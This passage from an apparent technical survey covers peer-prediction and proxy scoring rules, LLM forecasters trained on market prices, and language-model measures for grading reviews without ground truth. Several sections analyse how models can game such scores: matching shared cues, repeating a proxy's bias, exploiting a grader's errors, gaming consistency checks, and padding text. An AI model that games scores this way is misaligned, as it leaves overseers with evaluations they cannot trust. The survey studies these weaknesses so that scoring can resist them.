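| Both report whether the claim has an even number of letters | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both report the first model's check | 0.42 | 0.176 |
| Both answer "yes, no, yes, no" to the same four questions | 0.67 | 1 |

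If the claims are either all true or all false, honest models agree as often on different claims as on the same one, so the penalty for the first kind of agreement cancels the reward for the second. This could easily happen with claims taken from a single unreliable document.

The letter count is the shared cue discussed earlier. It varies from claim to claim, so the penalty cancels only half of what the agents gain by matching.

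The data processing inequality applies only if each report depends solely on the agent's own signal. Two models that share one check score far higher than two that check separately, while doing half the work. Models that make identical mistakes score the same 0.42 without communicating. Honesty is still a best reply for them, but their scores overstate what they know about the claims.

For the agreement rule and correlated agreement, assuming that an agent uses the same strategy on every question is harmless as long as each agent gets the questions in its own random order. Shnayder and colleagues prove that varying the strategy from question to question then has the same expected payment as mixing those strategies at random. Their proof requires the expected payment to be linear in the joint probabilities of the reports, so it doesn't cover the determinant payment, which is nonlinear. An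 agent that can read the whole batch before answering may also let its answer to one question depend on its answers to others. For example, a reviewer may not want to reject every paper.

Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, proves that honesty is a best reply even among these strategies, provided that each peer sticks to one strategy. In a batch of two yes-or-no questions, the expected determinant is zero unless the agent receives two different signals and gives two different reports. The agent can then either match its reports to its signals or reverse them, and its expected score is highest if it does the same in both batches. But honesty is no longer a best reply to every peer. Against a peer that always answers "yes, no, yes, no", an honest agent has an expected score of 0, while an agent that copies the pattern gets 1. Even if both agents were honest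 and their signals were perfect and evenly split between "yes" and "no", each would have an expected score of only 1/4. Shuffling the questions separately for each agent defeats this pattern, unless the agents can recognize the questions and restore a common order.

### How many questions a rule needs

The determinant mechanism needs four yes-or-no questions, and no rule with the same guarantees can use fewer. The probability of any sequence of answers is a product of entries in the joint table, one per question, so the expected payment is a polynomial in those entries whose degree is at most the number of questions. Shannon information contains a logarithm and isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of questions gives an unbiased estimate of it.

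Suppose that independent reports must earn zero on average, and that no agent can gain by distorting its signals. The expected payment then cannot be negative, because an agent could raise it to zero by answering at random. With two possible answers, reports are independent wherever the determinant is zero, so the expected payment must be zero there too. A polynomial that is zero there and never negative on either side must have the square of the determinant as a factor, much as x² touches zero without crossing it. The determinant has degree 2, so its square has degree 4.

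Aznag and colleagues prove that with three or fewer yes-or-no questions, any such payment is zero on average. With four or five questions, the determinant measure is the only option, apart from rescaled versions of it. With six or more, there are others. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works with three questions because it assumes a positive correlation. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, proves that in general, for n possible answers, 2n questions are necessary and sufficient. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) had already constructed further rules of this kind. If the two agents have different numbers of possible answers, for example if one gives up to five stars and the other says only "good" or "bad", every such rule pays the agent with more options zero on average.

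With three or more answers, the determinant can be zero even when the reports are related. In the proof-checking example, a proof is either broken or sound, so the 3 × 3 table of joint probabilities is a mixture of only two patterns, and its determinant is zero. Honest models would earn nothing on average, however many proofs they checked. Kong shows that when both agents have the same set of answers, every rule with a fixed number of questions and the same guarantees also pays zero in such cases.

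A designer who wants to reward such reports must give up one of the requirements. Kong's four-question rule works for any number of answers, and its average reward is the sum of the squared entries of the Δ table. It protects against relabelling, ignoring the signal, and random mixtures of the two, but not against every distortion. In the proof-checking example, honest models receive 0.0229 on average, but a model that calls minor errors severe receives 0.0272 on average against an honest peer.

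Aznag and colleagues instead let the number of questions vary. They derive a measure of mutual information from the quadratic scoring rule and estimate it without bias from fewer than three questions on average, although a single run may need many more. Any real loss of information lowers this measure, so it also rewards honest proof-checkers. For the determinant measure with two possible answers, they give an estimate that doesn't depend on the order of the questions and prove that it has the lowest variance for a fixed number of questions.

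### Bonuses, grades and finer impressions

An agent that cares about reaching a threshold may prefer a safe score to a higher average. Zhang and colleagues show with a two-question case how correlated agreement can fail for such an agent. Suppose two models check two claims, and each claim serves once as the bonus question and once as the penalty question. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0 every time. An honest model scores 1 with probability 0.138, −1 with probability 0.058, and 0 otherwise. If the questioner dismisses any model with a negative score, the constant answer is safer.

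One remedy is a lottery in which the questioner rescales the score to lie between 0 and 1 and awards a fixed prize with that probability. Here, an honest agent wins with probability 0.54 and an agent that always gives the same answer wins with probability 0.50, so any agent that wants the prize should be honest. However, the lottery adds noise, which lowers the score's sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues define sensitivity as how much the expected score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. They recover some of it by dividing the questions into groups, holding a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

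Another proposed rule, enforced agreement, applies to questions with two answers. The questioner decides in advance how many answers of each kind to count. If an agent gives too many "yes" answers, the questioner changes randomly chosen ones to "no" before scoring the agent on its matches with a peer, so the agent gains nothing by saying "yes" too often. In most simulated settings, simply enforcing an equal split was more sensitive than the other rules with this stronger guarantee.

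Agents may also see more than they can report. This was true of the earlier essay graders, whose threshold for "high" drifted under output agreement until everyone gave the same grade. Frongillo and colleagues find that the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh removes this drift towards constant answers but leaves the teacher little control over the standard. Suppose the teacher sets the threshold at 0.1. A grader whose impression is exactly 0.1 believes a peer has a 51.6 percent chance of being below the threshold, while 52.8 percent of all impressions are below it. Because this grader thinks "low" is less likely than usual, she expects a higher reward for reporting "high". Graders just below the threshold have the same incentive, so the threshold drifts back to 0, the only finite value at which it can stay. Frongillo and colleagues find similar limits for the determinant mechanism and correlated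 agreement. They get more flexibility by collecting three grades and converting them to two afterwards.

Rankings avoid the problem in some settings. Chen and colleagues pay agents for agreeing on which of two items is better. The natural threshold is then a difference of zero, where output agreement already works as long as agents share no list or cue. Honest ranking improves the whole distribution of payments, even when agents differ in accuracy and observe much more than an order. Chen and colleagues tested this payment on simulated rankings and a data set of sushi preferences, and it had the highest normalized sensitivity of the rules they compared.

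## Scoring forecasts against an estimate of the missing outcome

The rules described so far score an agent by comparing its report with a peer's. A questioner who wants probabilities can instead use an ordinary proper scoring rule with an estimate in place of the missing outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) suggest this in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* for questions that take years to resolve, such as whether humanity will have travelled to Mars by 2030. They call the estimate a proxy.

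### How the proxy's bias moves the forecast

Suppose an event has probability θ and a forecaster who knows this reports y. The proxy is a number between 0 and 1, with mean m and variance V. Under the quadratic rule, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is 1 − (y − proxy)². The average squared distance to a random number is the squared distance to its mean plus its variance, so

Expected score = 1 − (y − m)² − V

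If the proxy is unbiased (m = θ), the expected score is the score against the true probability, 1 − (y − θ)², minus the proxy's variance. The forecaster can't affect that variance, so she does best by reporting θ. The real outcome is itself an unbiased proxy, with variance θ(1 − θ). If the proxy has a bias of b, its mean is θ + b, and the forecaster does best by reporting θ + b.

For an event with probability 0.7, the expected scores are:

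| Scored against | Reports 0.6 | Reports 0.7 | Reports 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real outcome | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| An unbiased proxy (0.6 or 0.8, equally likely) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| A biased proxy (0.5 or 0.7, equally likely) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The first two rows differ by 0.20 throughout, so they give the same incentives. In the last row, the proxy is 0.1 too low on average and the best report is 0.6.

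The main danger of scoring forecasts against a proxy is that a forecaster who can predict the proxy's errors scores better by repeating them, and one who can influence the proxy can create errors that raise their own score. Witkowski and colleagues expect any proxy built from forecasts to be slightly biased, but they think it perhaps unlikely that a strategic forecaster would know the bias. A model trained on such scores can learn to reproduce the bias without first identifying it, because training rewards whatever scores well.

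Witkowski and colleagues' own proxy is the average of all the forecasts, moved towards whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer. They adjust the average because it tends to be too close to 0.5 when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80 or 20 percent of the time, with both equally likely, and two people each flip it once in private and see heads. Each should give the next flip a 0.68 chance of heads, so their average is also 0.68, but someone who knew about both flips would say 0.76. In their experiments, they replace the average a with a² / (a² + (1 − a)²).

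Suppose the forecasters are copies of one model and always give the same answer. Without the push, the proxy equals their forecast, so any forecast gets a perfect score. With the push, a shared forecast of 0.7 produces a proxy of 0.845, so each copy would score better by forecasting higher. If they all do, the proxy rises again, and the forecasts move towards certainty.

### Correcting for a reference that is sometimes wrong

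Often the only stand-in for the outcome is a yes-or-no answer that may be wrong. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, show how to use such a reference without first removing its bias, provided that the questioner knows how often it is wrong. Let e0 be the probability that the reference is "yes" when the truth is "no", and e1 the probability that it is "no" when the truth is "yes". Write S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) for the scores that a forecast q would earn under a proper scoring rule if the truth were "yes" or "no". The corrected scores are:

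- if the reference is "yes": [ (1 − e0) S(q, 1) − e1 S(q, 0) ] / (1 − e0 − e1)
- if the reference is "no": [ (1 − e1) S(q, 0) − e0 S(q, 1) ] / (1 − e0 − e1)

To prove that these are unbiased, suppose the truth is "yes". The reference is then "yes" with probability 1 − e1 and "no" with probability e1. With these weights, the average coefficient of S(q, 0) in the numerator is −(1 − e1)e1 + e1(1 − e1) = 0. The average coefficient of S(q, 1) is (1 − e1)(1 − e0) − e1e0 = 1 − e0 − e1, which cancels the denominator and leaves S(q, 1). The same calculation with the roles exchanged gives S(q, 0) when the truth is "no". The expected score therefore equals the score under the ordinary rule, as long as the reference is independent of the forecaster's information once the truth is given.

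With e0 = 0.2 and e1 = 0.3, the denominator is 0.5. The corrected scores are 1.6 S(q, 1) − 0.6 S(q, 0) for a "yes" and 1.4 S(q, 0) − 0.4 S(q, 1) for a "no". Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 0.8 would earn 0.96 if the event happened and 0.36 if it didn't, so its corrected scores are 1.32 and 0.12. These average out correctly in both cases:

- the event happens: 0.7 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.96
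- it doesn't: 0.2 × 1.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.36

Without the correction, a forecaster who believes the outcome is "yes" with probability 0.8 expects the reference to be "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, so she would report 0.60.

The correction increases the score's variance, which for this forecaster is six times that of a score against the real outcome. The variance grows without limit as e0 + e1 approaches 1, where the reference contains no information about the truth.

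### Estimating the error rates from peers

Nobody hands the questioner e0 and e1, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from the reports. For each question, they pick a random peer and draw a "yes" with the probability that the peer stated. This draw is the reference. Over many questions, they then measure how often one random peer's draw is "yes" (c₁), how often two peers' draws are both "yes" (c₂) and how often three are (c₃). If p is the share of questions whose true answer is "yes", and peers err independently,

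c₁ = p(1 − e1) + (1 − p)e0

c₂ = p(1 − e1)² + (1 − p)e0²

c₃ = p(1 − e1)³ + (1 − p)e0³

These are three equations with three unknowns. If the peers are the claim-checking models and report "yes" or "no", the three frequencies are 0.70, 0.53 and 0.415. Solving the equations recovers the example's original values, e0 = 0.3, e1 = 0.2 and p = 0.8, without looking up any of the claims.

Swapping the labels "true" and "false" gives a second solution that fits the same frequencies, with e0 = 0.8, e1 = 0.7 and p = 0.2. To rule it out, the questioner has to know whether more than half of the claims are true. Comparing four or more peers at a time adds no information. With enough questions and agents, honesty is then a best reply to any strategies the peers use, provided that each peer uses the same one on every question.

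The method fails badly when peers share mistakes. Suppose all the peers copy one model's check. All three frequencies are then 0.70, and solving for the two error rates gives zero for both. The questioner would then score forecasts against that one check as if it were the truth. When the check comes back "no", the claim still has a 0.533 probability of being true, but a forecaster who knows the result scores best by reporting 0. Liu and colleagues assume that peers do not share information in this way.

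The estimates also require at least three reports per question and questions similar enough to share one pair of error rates. Questions with more than two outcomes are harder because they involve many more error rates, and because "option B" on one question has no natural counterpart on the next.

### Results on real forecasts

Witkowski and colleagues tested their proxy on 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers forecast geopolitical events. With 30 questions, they estimated that the quadratic score identified the better of two forecasters with probability 0.82 using real outcomes and 0.73 using the proxy. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better, presumably because it varies less than outcomes do.

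Liu and colleagues tested surrogate scores on 14 data sets, seven from forecasting tournaments and seven from the experiments of Prelec, Seung and McCoy. Forecasters' surrogate scores had a correlation above 0.8 with their real scores on nine data sets, more than for any of the four other peer-based scores. But the surrogate scores understated forecasters' errors by about 20 percent, as one would expect if the forecasters shared some mistakes. When the researchers kept only four or five forecasts per question, the surrogate scores' lead shrank, and for two of the three scoring rules tested, the proxy score of Witkowski and colleagues had a correlation above 0.8 on more data sets than the surrogate scores did.

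Peer-based scores can also be used to choose which forecasts to average. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, ranked forecasters by such scores and averaged only the forecasts of the top tenth, or of the top ten people in small groups. They measured accuracy with a Brier penalty between 0 and 2, where lower is better and always answering 50 percent gets 0.5. Averaged over 14 data sets from the same sources, the penalty was 0.290 for the plain average of all forecasters and between 0.221 and 0.230 for the average of the selected ones. Results did not differ significantly among the five scores used for selection, which included the determinant mechanism and correlated agreement.

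Selecting forecasters by their agreement with peers didn't help on every data set. On one with 20 people and 90 questions, the plain average had a penalty of 0.473, while the selected forecasters had penalties between 0.522 and 0.536, worse than answering 50 percent every time. Agreement with peers evidently didn't identify the more accurate people there.

### Markets that settle themselves

Forecasts can also arrive one after another, as in a prediction market. A later forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and has some information of her own, so her forecast can stand in for the outcome. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a market on this idea:

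1. Traders arrive in turn. Each sees the forecasts so far and announces a new one.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
3. The last trader's forecast, r, settles the market. A trader who moved the forecast from q to q′ earns r ln(q′/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q)), which is positive if the move brought it closer to r.
4. The last k traders get a flat fee instead.

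The mechanism includes the flat fee because a trader can mislead the next one. In an example from the paper, the market starts at 0.5, and the first trader's information leads her to a forecast of either 0.49 or 0.99. The second trader knows almost nothing and will roughly repeat the first trader's forecast. Suppose the first trader's honest forecast is 0.49 and the market settles on the second trader's forecast. The first trader earns almost nothing by reporting 0.49, but if she reports 0.99, the market settles at about 0.99 and she earns 0.64.

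She no longer gains by lying once enough independently informed traders follow her, because their information outweighs hers. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of later traders, k, which depends on how informative the traders' signals are. For traders with the signals of the claim-checking models, 12 are enough. Honesty is then a strict equilibrium, under the usual assumptions of a common prior and independent errors. If everyone repeats the current forecast, nobody earns anything because nobody moves it, but relabelling remains an equilibrium.

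Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the market on people, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* is sceptical that it would work, calling such a market a bubble without a fundamental value. The organisers of one market, on whether scientific studies would replicate, settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long, and the forecasts turned out to be right for 75 percent of the studies. The review discounts this apparent success because the traders had believed they were in an ordinary market. Contrary to the bubble charge, the theorem gives traders a reason to be honest, but only if they expect later traders to be honest and informed.

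### Language models trained on market prices

The price on an ordinary prediction market can stand in for the outcome of a question that is still open. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small language models on the 512 busiest yes-or-no questions on the betting site Polymarket. Each model read a short news summary and gave a probability, which earned a higher reward the closer it was to the current price. The reward was a negative cross-entropy, the same kind of logarithmic score that Srinivasan and colleagues use. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from −1.66 to −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, scored −0.62 without this training. These scores measure agreement with the market, so they can't show whether the small model would predict events better.

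Levy chose prices over outcomes because a single outcome is a noisy signal. To test this, Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. After 512 problems, a model rewarded for closeness to the answer was right about 75 percent of the time. A model rewarded on the result of a coin flip weighted by that chance was right about 65 percent of the time, no better than one rewarded only for correct formatting (67.5 percent). In a note added in October 2026, Levy says a known flaw in the training algorithm probably weakened the outcome-based results in the thesis.

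A model that can see the price can get a perfect reward by copying it. Levy found the exact or nearly exact price in eight of the 1,024 news summaries, too few to explain the results. Copying the price is also hard to beat on accuracy against actual outcomes. *ForecastBench*, a test of forecasting models, supplies the crowd's estimate with some questions, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls this estimate the most powerful single input for those questions. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the market price had an error score of 0.232 on 104 questions where the market was uncertain. The best model tested did worse, scoring 0.254, even though it was scored on the full set of questions, which was easier. The comparison did not include the newest models.

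Training on the price can therefore improve a weak forecaster, but a model rewarded only for matching the price gains nothing by correcting the market's errors. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this objection and recommends rewarding models on both prices and outcomes, with less weight on prices from markets with few participants. For instance, if the price is 60 percent and the event happens, a training scheme can accept any forecast between 60 and 75 percent as correct. Using the outcome trains the model away from the market's errors, but the questioner has to wait until the outcome is known.

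Other substitutes need neither a price nor an outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains a forecaster on questions that are still open, so that it can't find the answers online. Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades each stretch of the forecaster's work against a rubric. The forecaster can then exploit the grader's errors to raise its reward, as it could exploit a market's. Researchers have also checked whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Levy notes that models can game such checks. A model that gives both the event and its opposite a probability of 50 percent passes without knowing anything about the event.

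## Using a language model to score free text against other free text

The earlier rules depend on how often each pair of answers occurs together. Two possible answers give only four pairs to count, but counting doesn't work for prose because hardly any two reviewers write the same review. Reviewers also can't give a probability for every review a colleague might write, as the Bayesian truth serum would require.

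A language model can assign a probability to any text, given any other text. The mechanism of Miller and colleagues scores a report by how well it predicts a peer's report. Lu and colleagues apply this mechanism to written reviews, using a language model to supply the forecast that the questioner would otherwise have to calculate from a known prior.

### Predicting one review from another

Their generative peer prediction mechanism (GPPM) scores a review x against a peer's review y in four steps:

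1. A language model rewrites both reviews in a standard format.
2. A second model reads x, along with an instruction to write another reviewer's judgements of the same paper.
3. Instead of letting this model write freely, the mechanism feeds it y one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and records the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it.
4. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

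log P(y | x) = Σₖ log P(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

Suppose the model gives the peer's review a log probability of −200 before reading x and −185 after. Reading x raises the log probability by 15, which makes the peer's review about 3.3 million times as probable. The reviewer can't affect the −200, so subtracting it doesn't change her incentives.

The rewriting in step 1 removes each reviewer's writing style. Otherwise, if two reviewers both wrote in short, blunt sentences, one review would help the model predict the other's wording, whatever the reviewers thought of the paper. The rewriting also drops summaries of the paper, which any reviewer could produce.

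For commercial models that don't provide token probabilities, Lu and colleagues split the peer's review into separate judgements and ask a chatbot to rate how strongly x supports or contradicts each one, from −3 to 3. The sum of the ratings replaces the gain in log probability. On academic reviews, this version was less sensitive to lost information than the token-based one.

The guarantee holds because the logarithmic rule is proper. Suppose the peer is careful and honest. If the model's predictions were exact, a careful and honest reviewer's expected score would be −H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the peer's review that remains after reading hers. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's prediction is at most ε, her expected score is lower by at most ε. If she skims the paper or misreports, her expected score is at most −H(Y|X′), where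 X′ is the review she submits instead and H(Y|X′) is at least as large as H(Y|X). She therefore can't gain more than ε in expected score by departing from careful, honest reviewing, and her expected score is higher than if she skims by at least the extra information a careful review gives about the peer's review, minus ε.

Lu and colleagues call the assumption about ε strong. It applies to a whole review, and errors add up over tokens, so an average error of 0.1 per token makes ε equal to 30 for a review of 300 tokens. In their experiments, replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the score by an average of 2.9. A guarantee with an ε of 30 is too loose to explain a difference that small, so the case for the mechanism depends on the experiments.

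### Removing what everyone can read in the abstract

A reviewer who reads only a paper's abstract can still mention its topic and methods, which helps predict other reviews. The abstract is a shared cue, like the number of letters in a claim. Lu and colleagues' second mechanism, GSPPM, also gives the abstract to the predicting model. The score becomes log P(y | x, θ), where θ is the abstract or another synopsis. A review that only restates the abstract adds nothing to the prediction, so it scores about the same as an empty one.

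They tested both versions on reviews of 300 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020, before reviewers commonly used language models. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, made the predictions. In each of 500 comparisons, they replaced a human review with one that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote after being given the paper.

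| | GPT-3.5 review: average fall in score | GPT-3.5 review: share of cases with a fall | GPT-4 review: average fall in score | GPT-4 review: share of cases with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the abstract | 10.0 | 71% | 2.9 | 56% |
| With the abstract | 9.2 | 76% | 5.4 | 66% |

Conditioning on the abstract helped most against GPT-4, where the average drop in score grew from 0.14 to 0.36 standard deviations. Lu and colleagues assumed that the human reviews were the best and GPT-3.5's the worst, and the scores fit that order.

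A single score is still weak evidence of a review's quality. Deleting every other sentence of a human review lowered its score under the first mechanism in only 62 percent of cases, and even replacing the review with one of a different paper lowered the score in only 85 percent. For Yelp restaurant reviews, which are shorter and more varied, the figures were 55 and 67 percent. An incentive scheme only requires worse reviews to score lower on average, but grading individual reviews requires a more reliable score.

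### From payment to grading

Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turn the mechanism into a grade called the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information (GEM):

GEM(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

Both texts go through the rewriting step first. The exact version of this difference, averaged over many papers, equals the Shannon mutual information between the two reviewers' texts. A variant, GEM-S, adds a synopsis to both terms. Qiu and colleagues use the same gain in log probability, with small models as the predictors.

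The reference review y doesn't have to be good. Suppose one candidate's reviews contain the same information as another's, but with random noise added. By the data processing inequality, the noisier candidate can't share more information with the reference. Given unlimited papers and a prediction error of at most ε, the noisier candidate's GEM score can therefore exceed the other's by at most ε. The guarantee covers only pairs of candidates related in this way, so it doesn't rank two reviewers who notice different problems. It also assumes that the candidate and the reference are independent given the paper, which fails if they share mistakes.

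To compare GEM with human opinion, Xu and colleagues used about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. An instructor had graded each review A, B or C. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters made the predictions and GPT-4o did the rewriting. The rank correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.30 without rewriting, 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S. It was higher, at 0.54, for a GPT-4o "examiner" prompted to grade each review on criteria such as coverage and constructiveness.

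However, the examiner's scores were easier to manipulate. The next table shows how much the average score changed, in standard deviations, when Xu and colleagues altered ICLR 2023 reviews.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o examiner | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete them and let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Replace it with a review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
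| GPT-4o rephrases it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 rephrases it | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Add the same empty sentences to every review | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The examiner gave a higher score to a fluent review by a model that had seen only the abstract than to a human review of the whole paper. GEM and GEM-S lowered the score in every row, although the examiner was much more sensitive to deleted sentences.

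Much of this resistance depends on the rewriting step. When Xu and colleagues rewrote the text with Llama 3.2 90B instead of GPT-4o, empty sentences raised the GEM score by 0.14 standard deviations and Llama's rephrasing raised it by 0.12. The correlation with the instructor's grades also fell, to 0.27. Padding cannot raise the true mutual information, because of the data processing inequality, but it can raise an estimate of it. An examiner that graded GPT-4o's rewritten versions might also resist padding.

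### GRE-bench and its human baseline

Xu and colleagues used GEM to build GRE-bench, which grades language models on their reviews of recent papers. Conferences publish new papers and human reviews every year, so the benchmark can use material that wasn't in the models' training data.

Its published rankings are now mainly of historical interest. On 300 papers from ICLR 2023, Claude 3 Opus scored highest of 20 models. Larger models generally beat smaller ones from the same family, which Xu and colleagues take as support for GEM. But when Llama 3.1 70B made the predictions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher (19.3) than DeepSeek-R1 (17.3), a much more capable reasoning model. The order reversed when Llama 3.1 8B made the predictions.

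The two predictors produced nearly the same ranking of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but different scores. Claude 3 Opus scored 25.8 with the larger predictor and 60.9 with the smaller one. The mutual information between texts doesn't depend on the predictor used to estimate it, so GEM scores are better read as rankings than as amounts of information.

Several models scored higher than the average human reviewer on GEM, and on GEM-S when the synopsis was the abstract. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models were listing strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had already stated, which human reviewers tend to leave out. When they added a summary of these points to the synopsis, human reviewers scored highest. This fits their explanation, but it also means that the designer's choice of synopsis determines whether humans or models score higher.

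The human references are essential. If GPT-4o wrote all the reference reviews, Xu and colleagues warn, GPT-4o could unfairly get the highest score.

### Asking whether two texts have the same source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, replace the token probabilities with a question that any chatbot can answer. They show a model, the critic, two texts and ask whether these seem to come from the same source, such as two summaries of one article. Some pairs do and others don't. The score, called TVD-MI (for "total variation distance mutual information"), is

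true-positive rate + true-negative rate − 1

If the critic recognizes 90 percent of the same-source pairs and rejects 80 percent of the others, the score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A critic that always answers "same" recognizes all of the same-source pairs and rejects none of the others, so its score is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

This is Dasgupta and Ghosh's bonus and penalty in a new form. The critic classifies 90 percent of same-source pairs as matches and wrongly does the same for 20 percent of other pairs, and the difference is also 0.7. In the claim-checking example, a critic that counts answers as a match only when they are identical would score 0.66 + 0.42 − 1 = 0.08, the same score that honest models expect under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. For prose, the language model classifies which texts agree.

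*Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains why a yes-or-no answer is enough. The best critic for total variation only has to judge whether a pair of texts is more likely to come from one source than from two, not how much more likely. Any other critic gives a score that is too low, so TVD-MI is a lower bound on the true total variation. Up to rescaling, total variation is the only measure in the f-mutual information family whose best critic is bounded and gives only two answers.

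### Why a bounded measure needs fewer samples

Robertson and Koyejo also argue that a questioner needs less data to trust a bounded measure than an unbounded one. Suppose she sees N pairs of texts, all different, and knows nothing about how the texts are distributed. She can't tell whether there are billions of possible texts or only somewhat more than N², because repeats would be rare in both cases. Any lower bound she calculates must hold in the second case, where the paired texts can share less information.

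They turn this into a ceiling on what she can certify. Let M = 2kN², where k is a number she chooses. Except with probability 1/k plus the lower bound's own error rate, the bound can't exceed

- ln M for Shannon information
- 1 − 1/M for total variation

With 300 pairs and k = 10, M is 1.8 million and the ceiling for Shannon information is 14.4 nats. Certifying 50 nats would take about 16 billion pairs. GRE-bench used 300 papers and most of its scores were above 14.4 nats, so a user has to trust the predictor's probabilities. Total variation has a maximum of 1, and its ceiling with the same M is within a millionth of that.

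A high upper limit doesn't prove that anyone can reach it, but yes-or-no answers are easy to average. With 100 pairs of each kind and the example's rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the standard error of the score is 0.05.

Once the critic can match every text to its source, the score reaches its upper bound of 1, and further insight can't raise it. A review that names a paper's method and data set may be enough for a match. Total variation is easier to certify partly because it doesn't measure how much more information a very good review contains.

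### Ten kinds of text

Robertson and Koyejo tested TVD-MI on two translation datasets, seven summarization datasets and one dataset of ICLR reviews. For each dataset, they gave GPT-4o-mini about 30 instructions. Good-faith instructions asked for accurate work, sometimes in an unusual style. The others asked for distortions, such as altered facts or hints of a conspiracy, or for minimal effort. GPT-4o-mini also served as the critic and as a conventional judge that chose the better of two texts.

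They measured the gap between good-faith and other texts in standard deviations. They report means of 5.20 for TVD-MI, 2.70 for GPPM and 1.87 for a log-probability score similar to GEM, although their separate results for the ten data sets average 5.31, 2.42 and 1.97. Without access to the source, the judge averaged 0.29 and scored the bad reviews of ICLR papers higher than the good ones. With access, it averaged 3.51, more than GPPM or the log-probability score.

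TVD-MI did better than the judge with the source on eight of the ten data sets. The judge did better on literary translations (3.50 to 3.08) and medical summaries (8.14 to 6.53). Robertson and Koyejo repeated the test on parts of these two data sets with Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), and the judge did better again, by wider margins (4.74 to 1.85 and 9.68 to 6.71). TVD-MI is most useful when the judge doesn't have the source or can't understand it.

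These large effects come from averaging many comparisons. For single pairs, Robertson and Koyejo calculated the AUC, which here is the probability that a pair of faithful texts scores higher than a pair with one faithful text and one bad one. TVD-MI reached 0.70 to 0.77 on translations and summaries, where guessing would give 0.5, but only 0.54 on peer reviews, and no other method did better on those reviews.

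### Four surface attacks

They then altered summaries of Reddit stories in four ways that did not change their meaning. One changed the case of every fifth character, one added formatting tags with short codes, one added a row of X's, and one inserted short codes at regular intervals. The table gives the AUC for each score.

| | TVD-MI | GPPM | Log-probability score | Judge with source | Judge without source |
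|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed case | 0.707 | 0.562 | 0.618 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
| Formatting tags | 0.745 | 0.575 | 0.582 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| Padding | 0.759 | 0.602 | 0.614 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| Repeated codes | 0.714 | 0.606 | 0.552 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

Before the attacks, the AUC was 0.772 for TVD-MI and 0.655 for the judge with the source. TVD-MI therefore stayed the most accurate throughout, but the attacks raised its raw score by 0.07 on average without improving the summaries. An agent that only alters its own text can't increase the true mutual information, so either the critic made mistakes or the attack added information about the source. The codes may have added such information, since the researchers computed them from the context.

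The theory also only partly predicted the order of the results. The average effect size fell by 1.48 for TVD-MI and by 2.05 for the log-probability score, as expected, but by just 0.19 for GPPM, which is unbounded. Length seems to be a smaller problem, since its correlation with the scores was below 0.4 in absolute value and so could explain at most 16 percent of their variation.

### Shared detail that helps nobody

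The data processing inequality applies to an agent that distorts what it knows, but not to one that copies more detail from the source, useful or not, because another agent's text may contain the same detail. Robertson and Koyejo concede that such copying could raise the measured overlap while making the text worse for a human reader, and they didn't test agents that try to do it.

Their ICLR results suggest that the worry is justified. Faithful reviews by GPT-4o-mini scored 0.901 on TVD-MI, but its low-effort reviews scored 0.894 and its reviews with altered experimental results scored 0.893. The human reviews from the conference scored 0.818. Nearly all the other reviews came from GPT-4o-mini, so a human review that noted something different had less in common with them. The judges ranked the human reviews even lower, so asking about quality didn't solve the problem.

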